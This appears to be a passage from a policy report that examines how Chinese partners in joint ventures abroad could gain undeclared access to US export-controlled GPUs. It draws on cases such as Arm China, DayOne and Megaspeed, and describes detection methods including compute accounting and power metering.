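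How much China gained is debatable. TechNode's *Did AMD really give away keys to the kingdom* (2019) called the deal far from unique and argued that it did little to reduce Chinese dependence on American chips. Hygon's growth since then makes the second claim less convincing, though sales figures can't show how good its chips are or how much they rely on AMD's technology.

The AMD ventures differ from a data centre mainly in that AMD transferred knowledge, which its partner could keep using after the cooperation ended. The Chinese partner in the example venture would lose its computing power as soon as the servers stopped or someone cut its access, but would keep any models it had already trained. The AMD ventures were also in China, and the Chinese side openly held a majority stake in one of them. They are evidence that funding and contracts can outweigh a majority stake, but not that anyone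 has used such arrangements to gain hidden access to GPUs.

### Arm China

Arm, a British chip designer that belongs to the Japanese investment group SoftBank, had a Chinese joint venture, Arm China, that kept operating under a chief executive whom the board had dismissed. According to Yicai Global's *Battle for Control of Arm's China JV Rages On*, Arm held 47.3% of the shares and the Chinese private-equity firm Hopu held 36%, which together made more than four-fifths.

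Arm China's board dismissed the chief executive, Allen Wu, in June 2020 over an alleged conflict of interest, which he denied. Nikkei Asia's *SoftBank's Arm fires China head but unit says otherwise* reports that Arm announced two interim replacements, and that Arm China announced the next day that Wu would stay. Wu argued that the board's decision had no legal basis because nobody had properly called the meeting.

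Wu could keep control because he was the company's *legal representative*, the person registered with the Chinese authorities to act for it. He also had its official seal, or "chop", which works like a formal signature. According to PC Gamer's *Arm China finally boots rogue CEO that's held it hostage*, holding the seal let him effectively ignore the board. A Beijing lawyer in South China Morning Post's *UK chip firm Arm wrestles for control of Chinese joint venture* said the venture was bound by Chinese company law and its own by-laws, not by a foreign parent's terms.

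The dispute limited the owners' access to information as well as their authority. Arm had trouble carrying out audits and acknowledged in its annual report that the venture's financial data was unaudited, according to IT Pro's *Arm finally ousts China CEO to clear way for IPO*. In the example venture, a majority owner that can't get reliable accounts may also have trouble finding out who uses the GPUs.

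Replacing Wu took nearly two years. Arm (2022) announced that in April 2022 the board had voted unanimously for two new co-chief executives, Liu Renchen and Eric Chen, and that the Shenzhen authorities had registered Liu as legal representative. Tom's Hardware's *Arm Retakes Control of China Operation, Erratic CEO Replaced* reports that the authorities also issued a new seal and business licence. Even then, 430 employees apparently signed a letter saying that the company would continue under Wu. Che, writing in the South China Morning Post, attributes the end of the dispute partly to apparent help from the Chinese government.

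Arm China's owners had the votes to appoint a chief executive but could not enforce their decision. But Wu was resisting both of the main shareholders, so his case doesn't show a minority partner taking control. The source of his power was also specific to China. The example venture would come under Malaysian law, and its Chinese partner could not count on a registered seal or friendly local officials. An uncooperative manager in Malaysia could still cause delays by withholding passwords, records or access to the building, but the majority owner could go to a Malaysian court.

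### Ordinary data-centre finance

Many lawful data centres have similar financing, which is a strong reason not to read too much into an arrangement like the example venture's. Meta, the American owner of Facebook, has a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl to build Hyperion, a huge data-centre campus. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025) reports that the funds own 80% and Meta 20%. The example venture has the same split. Meta also manages Hyperion's construction and property.

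Meta will use the whole campus despite owning only 20% of the venture. The leases initially run for four years, with options to extend, according to Meta's announcement. Meta also promised the venture a capped payment if it leaves within 16 years and the campus has lost too much value. Data Center Frontier's *Meta's $27B Hyperion Campus* concludes that Meta keeps "execution control" while most of the project stays off its balance sheet. Meta's role is public because the company announced the main terms itself.

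But the Hyperion partners pay for the buildings and infrastructure in proportion to their stakes. Meta contributes 20% of the roughly $27 billion, while the Chinese partner in the example venture supplies 80% of the money. Hyperion shows that heavy use by a small shareholder can be normal, but it is a weaker precedent for a small shareholder supplying most of the money.

Large prepayments are also common in the chip industry. At the end of 2021, AMD had $916 million in prepaid long-term supply agreements to secure capacity from its vendors. These prepayments did not make AMD a hidden owner of the vendors. The example partner's $120 million prepayment is unusually large, at about 71% of the contract's value at the Oracle price, while Tencent agreed to pay Oracle about 30% upfront. But a new venture with no record of repaying debts might not find cheaper funding.

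Collateral and vetoes also have ordinary commercial purposes. A customer that has paid $120 million for services it hasn't received has good reason to ask for collateral. Without a veto, a 20% shareholder might be unable to stop the majority from selling the servers cheaply to one of its own companies. A Malaysian or American investor in the same position would probably ask for the same terms.

The contracts would be evidence of concealment if they contradicted what the venture told others. The example venture would mislead its server supplier if it said all its customers were Malaysian while a contract reserved 60% of the GPU-hours for the Chinese partner. A secret loan from the Chinese partner to cover the Malaysian firm's $32 million would also be suspicious, because the Chinese partner would have supplied all the money while appearing to own only a fifth of the company.

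## What can the partner that runs the servers do?

A contract can entitle the Chinese partner to 60% of the example venture's GPU-hours, but the people who run the servers decide from hour to hour whose work the GPUs do. If the partner employs those people, it can take more than its contract allows or let in users whom the venture never declared. No public case shows a joint-venture partner doing this, but it would require only the control over the servers that anyone running a large cluster needs.

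### The layers of a data centre

The lowest layer is the building, with its power supply, cooling and locks. The servers inside usually hold eight GPUs each, so the example venture has about 500 servers.

Each server also contains a small separate computer, the *baseboard management controller*, which lets staff restart or reconfigure the server remotely. According to the US National Security Agency, or NSA (2023), it runs independently of the server's operating system and works even when the server is shut down. Anyone with its password can control the server and bypass the usual security software. The American cybersecurity agency CISA (2023), which issued joint guidance with the NSA, warned that operators often neglect to secure these controllers.

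The next layer is the *scheduler*, the software that allocates GPUs. A customer submits a job and states how many GPUs it needs and for how long. The scheduler checks what the customer's account may use, puts the job in a queue, assigns it to free servers and starts it. It also logs the job so that the operator can bill for it. The remaining layers are the customer accounts, the storage for training data and finished models, and the networks. One network links the GPUs at high speed, and another connects the site to the outside world.

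*High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, divides a high-performance computing system into four zones. Customers log in through the access zone, and their jobs run in the computing zone and use data from the storage zone. The management zone, which only administrators may enter, contains the scheduler, identity records, monitoring software and job logs.

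Who controls each layer depends on what the customer rents. Under *colocation*, customers put their own servers in someone else's building. Under *bare-metal rental*, they rent whole physical servers, which Equinix's *What Is Colocation-Based Infrastructure as a Service?* (2023) recommends to companies that need more control than a public cloud offers. In a *managed cloud*, the provider runs everything underneath the customer's own work. Cloud customers often get virtual machines, which are slices of a server that the provider's software creates and limits, as DigitalOcean's *Bare Metal GPUs vs GPU Droplets* explains. The usual division is roughly this:

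| Layer | Colocation | Bare-metal rental | Managed cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and power | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Physical servers | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Remote server management | Customer | Usually provider | Provider |
| Scheduler | Customer | Usually customer | Provider |
| Accounts | Customer | Provider for the rental, customer for its own users | Provider for the customer, customer for its own staff |
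| Network and storage | Provider for the outside connection, customer for the rest | Shared | Mostly provider |

A joint venture can be both a customer and a provider. For example, it might keep its servers in a landlord's building and sell managed cloud to its own customers. The landlord would then know how much electricity the venture uses, but little about who uses the GPUs. Landlords in this position may have assumed that export controls were not their concern, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations*. The law firm now advises them to find out who owns the GPUs and who has access to them, including through sub-tenants.

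### Why backend access can matter more than shares

The partner that runs the servers has *backend access*, which is administrator-level access to the servers and to the software that allots them, beyond what an ordinary customer has. An administrator can create accounts, set how many GPUs each account may use, decide whose jobs go first and stop a running job. The partner also keeps records of who used the GPUs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) calls providers "inherently record keepers" because they need usage data for billing and for managing their resources.

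Security specialists regard this combination as a risk in any organisation. A US government standard, which CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users* reproduces, warns that administrators who are themselves the subject of an audit may block the auditing or modify the records. The standard therefore lets only some administrators manage the logs. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), a draft that NIST (2026) finalised in May, prioritises logging in the management zone and recommends that administrators do their own computing from ordinary accounts. Separate accounts would offer little protection if the Chinese partner ran the servers and also wanted the GPUs, because its employees could control both kinds of account.

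NIST wrote this guidance for high-performance computing in general, and nothing obliges a Malaysian venture to follow it. But a commercial GPU cluster has much the same structure, including one weakness. Guo and colleagues note that, depending on the configuration, full control of one server may amount to full control of the whole system. A contract that gives the Chinese partner "maintenance access" to a few machines could therefore give it control of the whole cluster, and an overseer can't tell from the contract alone whether it does.

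Even with a majority stake, the Malaysian owner needs the logs and somebody who can interpret them to know which jobs are running. It could dismiss the managers, though Arm's experience in China suggests that this can be slow. If it controls the building, it can also cut the power, but that would stop every legitimate customer's work as well.

There are good reasons to let the Chinese partner run the servers. For example, it may have better engineers. Backend access also reveals only limited information about customers. A provider can probably tell whether a large customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing power it uses, according to *Governing Through the Cloud*, but it can't check the details without seeing the customer's code or data. Some providers deliberately make this impossible by offering "confidential computing", which hides the customer's data from them,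 according to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). An honest Malaysian operator could therefore be unaware that a customer is passing its GPUs on to a Chinese firm.

### Declared and actual use in the example venture

Suppose the Chinese partner runs the example venture's servers under a management contract, but this time has no reserved capacity. The venture declares that Malaysian customers use 2,800 of the 4,000 GPUs, that 200 are under repair and that 1,000 are unsold, but the partner is actually using 1,000 GPUs. It might be using the unsold ones, or getting them through a Malaysian customer that exists mainly on paper.

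| Use of the GPUs | Declared | Actual, if the partner uses unsold GPUs | Actual, if a customer is a front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian customers | 2,800 | 2,800 | 1,800 |
| Chinese partner | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Under repair | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Unsold and idle | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The partner has 15.8 million TPP (1,000 × 15,824) in both cases. Since November 2026, the owner or operator of a working data centre has needed BIS authorisation to start providing a Chinese company with more than 12 million TPP, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

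An overseer could look for the missing GPUs with *compute accounting*. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the method: add up the declared and verified uses, and compare the sum with everything the chips could have done. In a 30-day month the venture has

4,000 GPUs × 720 hours = 2.88 million GPU-hours.

The declared customers account for 2.016 million GPU-hours (2,800 chips × 720 hours), and repairs account for another 144,000. That leaves 720,000 GPU-hours, during which 1,000 chips were supposedly idle.

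Electricity use can test that claim. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests counting chip-hours with meters on each server's power supply unit. If a busy H100 draws about 600 watts more than an idle one, 1,000 busy chips add about 600 kilowatts, which would be hard to overlook at a site whose GPUs can draw at most about 2,800 kilowatts in total.

The same sums cannot reveal that a customer is a front, because the declared hours match the actual hours, the chips reported as idle are idle, and the electricity bill is what it should be. Only the customer's name is false, so the overseer would have to find out who is behind the account.

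Compute accounting can also make an honest venture look guilty. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A customer might thus declare a training run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, to use the example in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. If all the Malaysian customers trained in this way, and the overseer estimated their use from the models they declared, it would arrive at

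2.016 million ÷ 1.5 = 1.344 million GPU-hours.

The unexplained 672,000 would be nearly as large as the 720,000 that the partner took in the first case. Metering the chips directly avoids this problem, because the meter also records the repeated work.

### The traces of redirection and diversion

Both versions of the example are redirection, since the GPUs stay in Malaysia. In a diversion, someone would send 125 of the servers to Shenzhen, which would leave different traces from redirection.

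| Trace | Redirection of 1,000 GPUs | Diversion of 1,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inventory | All 4,000 are there | 1,000 are missing |
| Power use | Normal for a busy site, perhaps too high for the declared work | Falls when the servers leave |
| Network traffic | Data goes to and from an undeclared user | The missing servers send and receive nothing |
| Allocation records | Jobs or accounts that don't fit the declared customers | No jobs on the missing servers |

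Diversion is easier to establish because it involves physical hardware. Inspectors can count the servers in Malaysia, provided they also check that the servers are genuine, and chips can turn up where they shouldn't be. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions the recent discovery of Nvidia B300s, a later Blackwell model, in a data centre used by China Telecom. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those figures would help to detect missing servers, but they would expose redirection only if the power use contradicted the venture's account of what its GPUs were doing.

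More detailed power readings can identify the type of work. During training, the GPUs alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. On simulated data, it detected at least 96% of training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%, when the operator did nothing to hide them. The method needs only two readings a second, from a meter outside the operator's control. It has not yet been tested on measurements from a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms.

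In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) took ten million readings a second from a single H200 GPU, recording 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their system distinguished training, the running of finished models and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not encountered before. An outside probe doesn't depend on the cooperation of the operator, who can falsify the readings a GPU reports about itself.

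Neither method identifies the user. If the example venture declared that its customers only ran finished models, a usage pattern typical of training would contradict that declaration. But if a Malaysian customer was supposed to be training a model, the power readings would look as expected no matter who was doing the training.

### Tencent's code and the suitcases of hard drives

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024), an attempt to work out from published training code which chips Tencent had used for two of its models, is now mostly of historical interest. The code relied on a communications library that works only with Nvidia GPUs, which excluded AMD's, and used a number format that Nvidia first supported in the A100's generation. For the larger model, Hunyuan-Large, the code also let GPUs in different servers exchange data directly, a feature that Nvidia restricts to its data-centre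 chips. That left the A100 and its successors as the possible chips.

The settings couldn't distinguish a restricted H100 from an H20, a slower chip that Nvidia was then allowed to sell to China, and Tencent had openly stated that it trained Hunyuan-Large on H20s. The evidence that Tencent used restricted chips also came from public statements. Tencent reported using A100s for an image model, and researchers on one of its video-game projects later reported using eight H100s. A100s were legal in China until October 2022, so Tencent's use of them doesn't prove that it obtained them unlawfully.

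The study is even weaker evidence of remote use. Gupta and colleagues took some finely tuned network settings as a clue that the GPUs were on Tencent's own premises, because cloud customers can rarely adjust such settings. A tenant with bare-metal servers might be able to, though, so the clue doesn't rule out renting. For remote access, they cited a 2023 Financial Times report that two sanctioned Chinese companies, iFlytek and SenseTime, had used A100s through the cloud company AI-Galaxy.

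The evidence from Malaysia is much more direct. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Huang and Lin, 2025), reports that four engineers flew there from Beijing in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Their employer, an unnamed Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, or about 2,400 GPUs if each server had the usual eight. The engineers had spent more than eight weeks in China preparing the data and the training program, because big changes would be difficult once they had left. They later took home several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports, according to Fortune's *Malaysia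 is verifying media reports* (2025).

The developer chose hard drives because an internet transfer could have taken months. Eighty terabytes is 640 trillion bits, so a connection that sustained 100 megabits per second would need

640 trillion ÷ 100 million = 6.4 million seconds, or 74 days.

At 10 gigabits per second it would take less than 18 hours. Bandwidth is therefore a real obstacle for a company with a slow international connection, but a minor one if the connection is fast. It also restricts input far more than output, since even the slow connection could carry 500 gigabytes of results in about 11 hours. An overseer who watched only for large transfers out of the data centre could easily miss a finished model. Monitoring only the network would also have missed the suitcases.

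The developer's rental arrangements are relevant to joint ventures. It first used the data centre in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Late that year, as Nvidia and its vendors began to audit the users of their chips more strictly, the data centre asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead. Both sides thought this might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered a company in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

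This arrangement resembles the front customer in the example. The data centre's operator knew who its real customer was, but its paperwork could show a local one. It is unclear whether any rule was broken, and Huang and Lin note that the layers of intermediaries between chip makers and Chinese users make this hard to judge. The developer was also a tenant, and nothing in the investigation suggests that it owned part of the data centre or had backend access. It depended on the operator's cooperation, which a partner that ran the servers itself would not need.

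### Partners, customers and audits as obstacles

Redirection uses up capacity that the venture could have sold. At the Oracle price of $14,000 per GPU a year, the 1,000 "unsold" GPUs in the example would bring in $14 million a year. The venture would also pay for the extra electricity, about 5.3 million kilowatt-hours a year, or $530,000 at 10 cents each. A Malaysian owner that gets 80% of the profit has good reason to ask why a quarter of the data centre has no customers. At the moment it might accept weak demand as the reason, since the region has more capacity than it can use, but the electricity bill would be harder to explain that way.

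The partner could instead take GPUs that other customers have paid for, but those customers would probably notice their jobs slowing down or waiting longer. Scattered spare hours are also more useful for small experiments or running a finished model than for training a large one.

These obstacles matter only if the Malaysian owner and the customers object. The owner might avoid asking questions if ending the partnership would force it to refund a large advance payment, and the partner could also pay the owner for the missing hours. A customer acting as a front would have no reason to object.

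Suppliers and landlords can impose checks from outside. Greenberg Traurig recommends that data centres require customers to certify how they will use the GPUs, renew those certificates regularly, accept audits, and lose their contracts if they break the terms. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia told data-centre operators in November 2026 that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. If Nvidia measures business in GPU-hours, a contract reserving 60% of the example venture's capacity for the Chinese partner would break that rule.

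But such a limit works only if the operator reports honestly which of its customers are Chinese. In the Malaysian case, the stricter audits led to a new name on the contract, but the same Chinese developer kept using the servers.

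## Which Chinese–foreign joint ventures run data centres abroad?

The best-known ventures between Chinese and foreign companies mostly rent out buildings and electricity, and their customers bring the servers. The example venture instead owns 4,000 H100s and may let its Chinese shareholder run them. Most of the public record on Southeast Asia concerns GDS, a Shanghai firm that is among China's biggest data-centre operators. It started buying land around Singapore in 2021 and has since given up control of its foreign business.

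### GDS and YTL in Johor

GDS apparently entered Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, without a partner. In July 2021 it agreed to buy land in Nusajaya Tech Park for a campus of 54 megawatts, according to GDS Holdings' *GDS Expands Platform to South East Asia* (2021). (The industry measures a data centre's capacity by the electrical power available to its servers.)

In April 2022, GDS agreed with YTL Power, a Malaysian utility company, to "co-develop" eight data centres totalling 168 megawatts at YTL's solar-powered park in Kulai, Johor. GDS Holdings' *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* (2022) gives 2024 as the opening date of the first phase. It does not list shareholdings, mention a jointly owned company, or specify who would run the buildings or whether they would hold GPUs. YTL's managing director said the partnership would "anchor" the park, which sounds more like a description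 of a large tenant than of a co-owner, so the project may never have been a joint venture in the strict sense.

Restricted GPUs did reach the park, but through a separate project. In December 2023 YTL announced an AI data centre with Nvidia, which YTL alone funded (The Edge Malaysia, 2024). YTL first planned to use H100s but switched in March 2024 to the GB200, a Blackwell model. It had finished the first building by the end of October 2025 (EdgeProp, *YTL Power completes first Nvidia-powered AI data centre in Johor*, 2025). YTL Power wholly owns the cloud business that sells the computing power (The Star, *YTL early adopter of Nvidia Blackwell Ultra*, 2025). The AI data centre accounts for 20 of the 500 megawatts that YTL has proposed for the park (The Star, *YTL Power's DC business to boost earnings growth*, 2025).

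Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research institute RAND, nevertheless saw "red flags" at the park when the AI Diffusion Rule came out in January 2025. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, he pointed out that YTL had made deals with both Nvidia and GDS, and said a Chinese company was operating the data centre next to the Nvidia cluster.

There is little evidence that GDS was operating anything at YTL's park. The Edge Malaysia listed it among the parties there in November 2024, with 168 megawatts, but analysts who toured the site a month later described its phases without mentioning GDS, according to The Edge Malaysia's *MIDF Research* (2024). The main customer in the working building was Sea, a Singaporean internet company, and an unnamed customer had taken a 40-megawatt building still under construction. In June 2026 DayOne (2026), which now holds GDS's former foreign business, listed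 two Malaysian campuses, neither at YTL's park. The plan seems to have lapsed, though GDS could conceivably be the unnamed customer.

Even with a working building next door, GDS staff would have needed accounts on YTL's systems, or help from people who had them, to use YTL's GPUs. Being neighbours would mainly have made it easier to carry servers away or lay a private cable. When The Edge Malaysia asked YTL's managing director about the sanctions risk of selling computing power to Chinese clients, he replied that YTL's lawyers and commercial team would have dealt with that risk before YTL invested. He did not say whether YTL had such clients.

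### From GDS International to DayOne

GDS set up a Singapore subsidiary, GDS International, in 2022 to hold its data centres outside mainland China. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2024), GDS still owned all of it in March 2024, when Boyu Capital and other private-equity investors agreed to put in $587 million. GDS's stake then fell with each round of investment, as The Business Times' *Singapore data centre operator DayOne opts for US IPO* reports:

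| Time | GDS's stake |
|---|---|
| Until the first outside investment in 2024 | 100% |
| After that investment | 52.7% |
| After a $1.2 billion round in December 2024 | 35.6% |
| After a $4.5 billion round and a share buyback, 2026 | 19.4% |

After the December 2024 funding round, GDS could no longer appoint a majority of the board and stopped consolidating the business in its accounts, according to Reuters (2025). The company took the name DayOne and began operating independently on 1 January 2025, as Data Center Dynamics reported.

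GDS is now the third-largest shareholder, with 19.4%. The American investment firm Coatue and the private-equity firm Hillhouse each hold about 19.5%, according to *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 智东西. Total Chinese ownership may be higher than 19.4%, because Hillhouse made its name by investing in Chinese companies and Boyu, another shareholder, is a Chinese private-equity firm. Whether their shares count as Chinese depends on where the funds are based and whose money they manage.

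In January 2026, GDS Holdings (2026) announced that it was selling $385 million of shares back to DayOne at almost 6.5 times what it had paid for them, which returned about 95% of its original investment. It intended to spend the money on its business in China, according to the property news site Mingtiandi. The sale looks like ordinary profit-taking, but the separation was probably also convenient for DayOne, since a Chinese parent could have become a liability with American investors and suppliers, as G42's Chinese investments did.

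DayOne describes its governance, operations, finance and technology as separate from those of GDS. Its remaining links to GDS are not good evidence that GDS still controls it. DayOne's chairman, Lim Ah Doo, was on the GDS board in 2022, but as an independent director. Part of DayOne's recent losses came from the cost of ending a customer-support arrangement with GDS, which removed a tie between the companies.

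### DayOne's customers

DayOne rents out space, power and cooling by the megawatt. Its contracts typically run for 10 to 15 years, and customers must pay for the capacity whether or not they use it. Customers install and run their own servers, an arrangement called colocation, so DayOne normally has no backend access. Owning shares in DayOne would not give a shareholder that access either.

Chinese companies are tenants in DayOne's data centres. DayOne's prospectus for a planned US listing, filed in October 2026, describes its biggest customer as a technology company with a leading short-video platform. That customer accounted for about $354 million of DayOne's $512 million in revenue in the first half of the year, or 69.2%. According to 智东西, the technology news site The Information identified the customer as ByteDance and said it had by September committed to 838 megawatts of capacity in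 Malaysia, Thailand and Finland. That is 36% of the 2.3 gigawatts that DayOne's customers have booked. Oracle was the second-biggest customer, with about 15% of revenue.

No public document shows restricted GPUs in ByteDance's part of these buildings. According to The Information, ByteDance uses the capacity for video services and online shopping. These can run largely on ordinary servers, although recommending videos may also take GPUs. Megawatts provide only an upper limit. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, the capacity could support

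838,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 = about 600,000 H100s.

This is 150 times as many as the example venture has, but the true number could be anywhere from zero upwards.

Chinese firms may also be using part of Oracle's share. In the ChinaTalk interview, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Oracle's capacity in Malaysia was "probably for ByteDance and other clients". If some of that capacity is in DayOne's buildings, ByteDance may be using more of DayOne's capacity than its own contracts cover. But Oracle, an American cloud company, would control those servers, and ByteDance would be an ordinary renter.

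DayOne also disclosed in its prospectus that two existing customers are on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies". It did not name them or give their share of revenue, so they could be large or very small tenants.

### The Batam venture with Indonesia's sovereign fund

The clearest joint venture in the group is in Indonesia. GDS signed a definitive agreement with the Indonesia Investment Authority (INA), the country's sovereign wealth fund, on 16 October 2023, according to Baker McKenzie (2023). They planned to build data centres across the country through a jointly owned company, starting on Batam, an island near Singapore. Data Center Dynamics reported that GDS had acquired the land there in November 2021 and planned two buildings with about 10,000 square metres of floor space.

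The split of shares between GDS and INA doesn't appear to be public. The Indonesian venture stayed with GDS International when it became DayOne, and by mid-2025 the bank UOB (2025) described DayOne and INA as the partners. INA invested in DayOne itself in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore’s DayOne files for US IPO joining data centre rush*. Through INA, the Indonesian state is therefore both DayOne's partner in Batam and one of its shareholders.

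GDS's interest in the venture is now small and indirect. If DayOne held 60% of the shares, for example, GDS's share of the profits would be

0.60 × 19.4% = 11.6%.

Unless GDS also kept a direct stake, its share of the venture could not exceed 19.4%, however DayOne and INA divided the shares. DayOne presumably operates the buildings, as it does elsewhere. The venture's announcements contain no customer names or evidence of restricted GPUs.

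Nvidia chips may come to Batam through another project. DayOne and Firmus, an Australian AI infrastructure company, plan a 360-megawatt campus there that will support Nvidia's DSX platform, a design for large AI data centres. It is unclear whether this campus would belong to the venture with INA. Firmus would probably supply and run the GPUs, while DayOne would be the landlord. The plan faces new obstacles. Data centres in Indonesia and three other countries have needed a US licence to buy such hardware since November 2026, and Firmus abandoned a stock-market listing in October.

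### Alibaba Cloud and SenseTime in Saudi Arabia

Alibaba Cloud and SenseTime, a Chinese AI firm that the US has blacklisted, each started a joint venture in Saudi Arabia in 2022. Alibaba Cloud's partner is the telecoms company STC, and SenseTime's is the state-owned Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence.

These ventures are relevant because a cloud or AI company usually brings software and engineers to a partnership, so even with a small stake it might get the backend access that GDS never needed as a landlord. But a Chinese company that makes the software doesn't necessarily control access to the system, because a Saudi partner could license a Chinese cloud platform and run it with its own staff. The comparison below leaves these ventures out because ranking them would require their current shareholdings, management contracts and chip inventories.

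### A review of 775 projects

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) present the broadest survey of who builds and runs data centres outside the United States. They searched for projects in 193 countries and found 775 existing and planned ones, with a recorded value of $360 billion. For each country, they asked the AI search tool Perplexity about "sovereign compute projects" such as data centres and supercomputers, then searched Google and industry databases if that gave no clear answer. They checked all the data by hand and recorded which companies owned, funded, equipped or operated each project.

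| | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies, any role | 27% | 68% | 41% | 93% |
| Chinese companies, any role | 12% | 5% | 6% | 0.3% |
| Chinese companies as operators outside China | 6% | 1% | 1% | 0% |

Chinese companies had a role in about one project in eight, but these projects were mostly small and had little to do with AI. The countries where only Chinese operators appeared were mainly in Africa and South Asia, such as Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh. Even if all $360 billion had gone to AI projects, 0.3% of it would be only about $1.1 billion.

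This is decent evidence that Chinese companies had little visible part in AI data centres abroad up to the third quarter of 2024, when Richardson and colleagues stopped collecting data. It is weaker evidence for the years since, because DayOne was then still part of GDS and ByteDance had not yet begun leasing Aolani's H100s.

The count also leaves out customers, the most common form of Chinese involvement. If ByteDance rented every server in a data centre, the centre would count as Chinese only if a Chinese firm also owned, funded, equipped or operated it. The researchers might easily have missed GDS, because their starting list of well-known operators included Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance but not GDS, though they could still have added it by hand. Asking about "sovereign" projects would also tend to turn up government schemes more readily than private landlords.

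The percentages also add up to exactly 100%, with third-country companies involved in 61% of projects, American companies in 27% and Chinese companies in 12%. Some projects must have involved more than one nationality, so the researchers seem to have put each project in only one group or ignored the overlaps. A joint venture with a Chinese shareholder and Nvidia chips would belong in both the Chinese and the American groups. If it were counted only as American, the 0.3% would leave out the arrangement that worries Washington.

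A quarter of the AI investment had no identifiable operator. In the unlikely case that Chinese companies operated all of it, their share would be about 25%. Richardson and colleagues think their figures probably understate how much computing power Chinese companies operate, because data on these companies is hard to find.

Much of the relevant information is private, so better searching would not solve all of this. YTL's managing director told The Edge Malaysia that confidentiality agreements prevented him from naming the AI data centre's customers. DayOne published its customer figures only because it wanted to sell shares in the United States, and even then ByteDance's name came from a press leak. In November DayOne put the listing on hold amid doubts about the value of AI data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *Singapore-based DayOne is said to pause US IPO plans*.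 If it stays private, it will presumably publish much less.

### How close are these ventures to the example?

| | Chinese shareholding | Chinese operational role | Restricted GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example venture | 20% | Can run the servers under a management contract | 4,000 H100s |
| GDS and YTL in Johor | Not published | Planned co-developer, with little sign of a working site | Only in YTL's own data centre |
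| DayOne | GDS: 19.4%, possibly more through funds | ByteDance runs its own servers as a tenant | No public evidence in ByteDance's space |
| DayOne and INA in Batam | At most 19.4%, held indirectly by GDS | None known since the separation from GDS | None known; a separate Nvidia-based campus is planned |

On paper, DayOne comes closest to the example. GDS's stake is almost the same as the Chinese partner's there, but GDS isn't known to use any of the computing power. More than two-thirds of the revenue comes from another Chinese company, ByteDance, which has capacity but no reported shares. GDS and ByteDance's commercial tie is older than DayOne, since GDS won its first order from ByteDance in 2020, according to The Information. There is no sign that GDS uses its shares on ByteDance's behalf, and it would have trouble doing so with less than a fifth of the shares and no board majority.

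ByteDance would also gain little from a stake in DayOne. It already runs its own servers in DayOne's buildings, so it has the access that the Chinese partner in the example would need a management contract to get. Its difficulty is obtaining licensed chips. The H200s that it and Alibaba asked BIS for were meant partly for Malaysia and Thailand, where ByteDance rents from DayOne, and owning shares in DayOne would not have helped that application. If restricted GPUs were found in ByteDance's part of a DayOne building, investigators would need to establish who had bought them and under what licence before looking at who owned DayOne.

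## What does the Megaspeed–Alibaba arrangement show?

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, imported about $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware into Southeast Asia and reportedly rented much of it to Alibaba. The arrangement was not a joint venture, and no public record shows that Alibaba held shares in Megaspeed, took part of its profits or chose its managers. But an Alibaba subsidiary paid Megaspeed large sums in advance and took security over the assets of Megaspeed's Malaysian unit. This gave Alibaba much of the financial leverage that the Chinese partner has in the example venture, without the 20% stake. It is the best-documented public case of how a Chinese firm can gain influence over a foreign owner of GPUs without any known shareholding.

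### From 7Road to Swiftdata

Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*, the businesswoman Alice Huang helped split it from 7Road in early 2023, five months after the first US chip controls. Thairath reports that 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company Huang controlled. In November 2023 she sold it to Swiftdata, a little-known Singapore company, and around that time it took the name Megaspeed.

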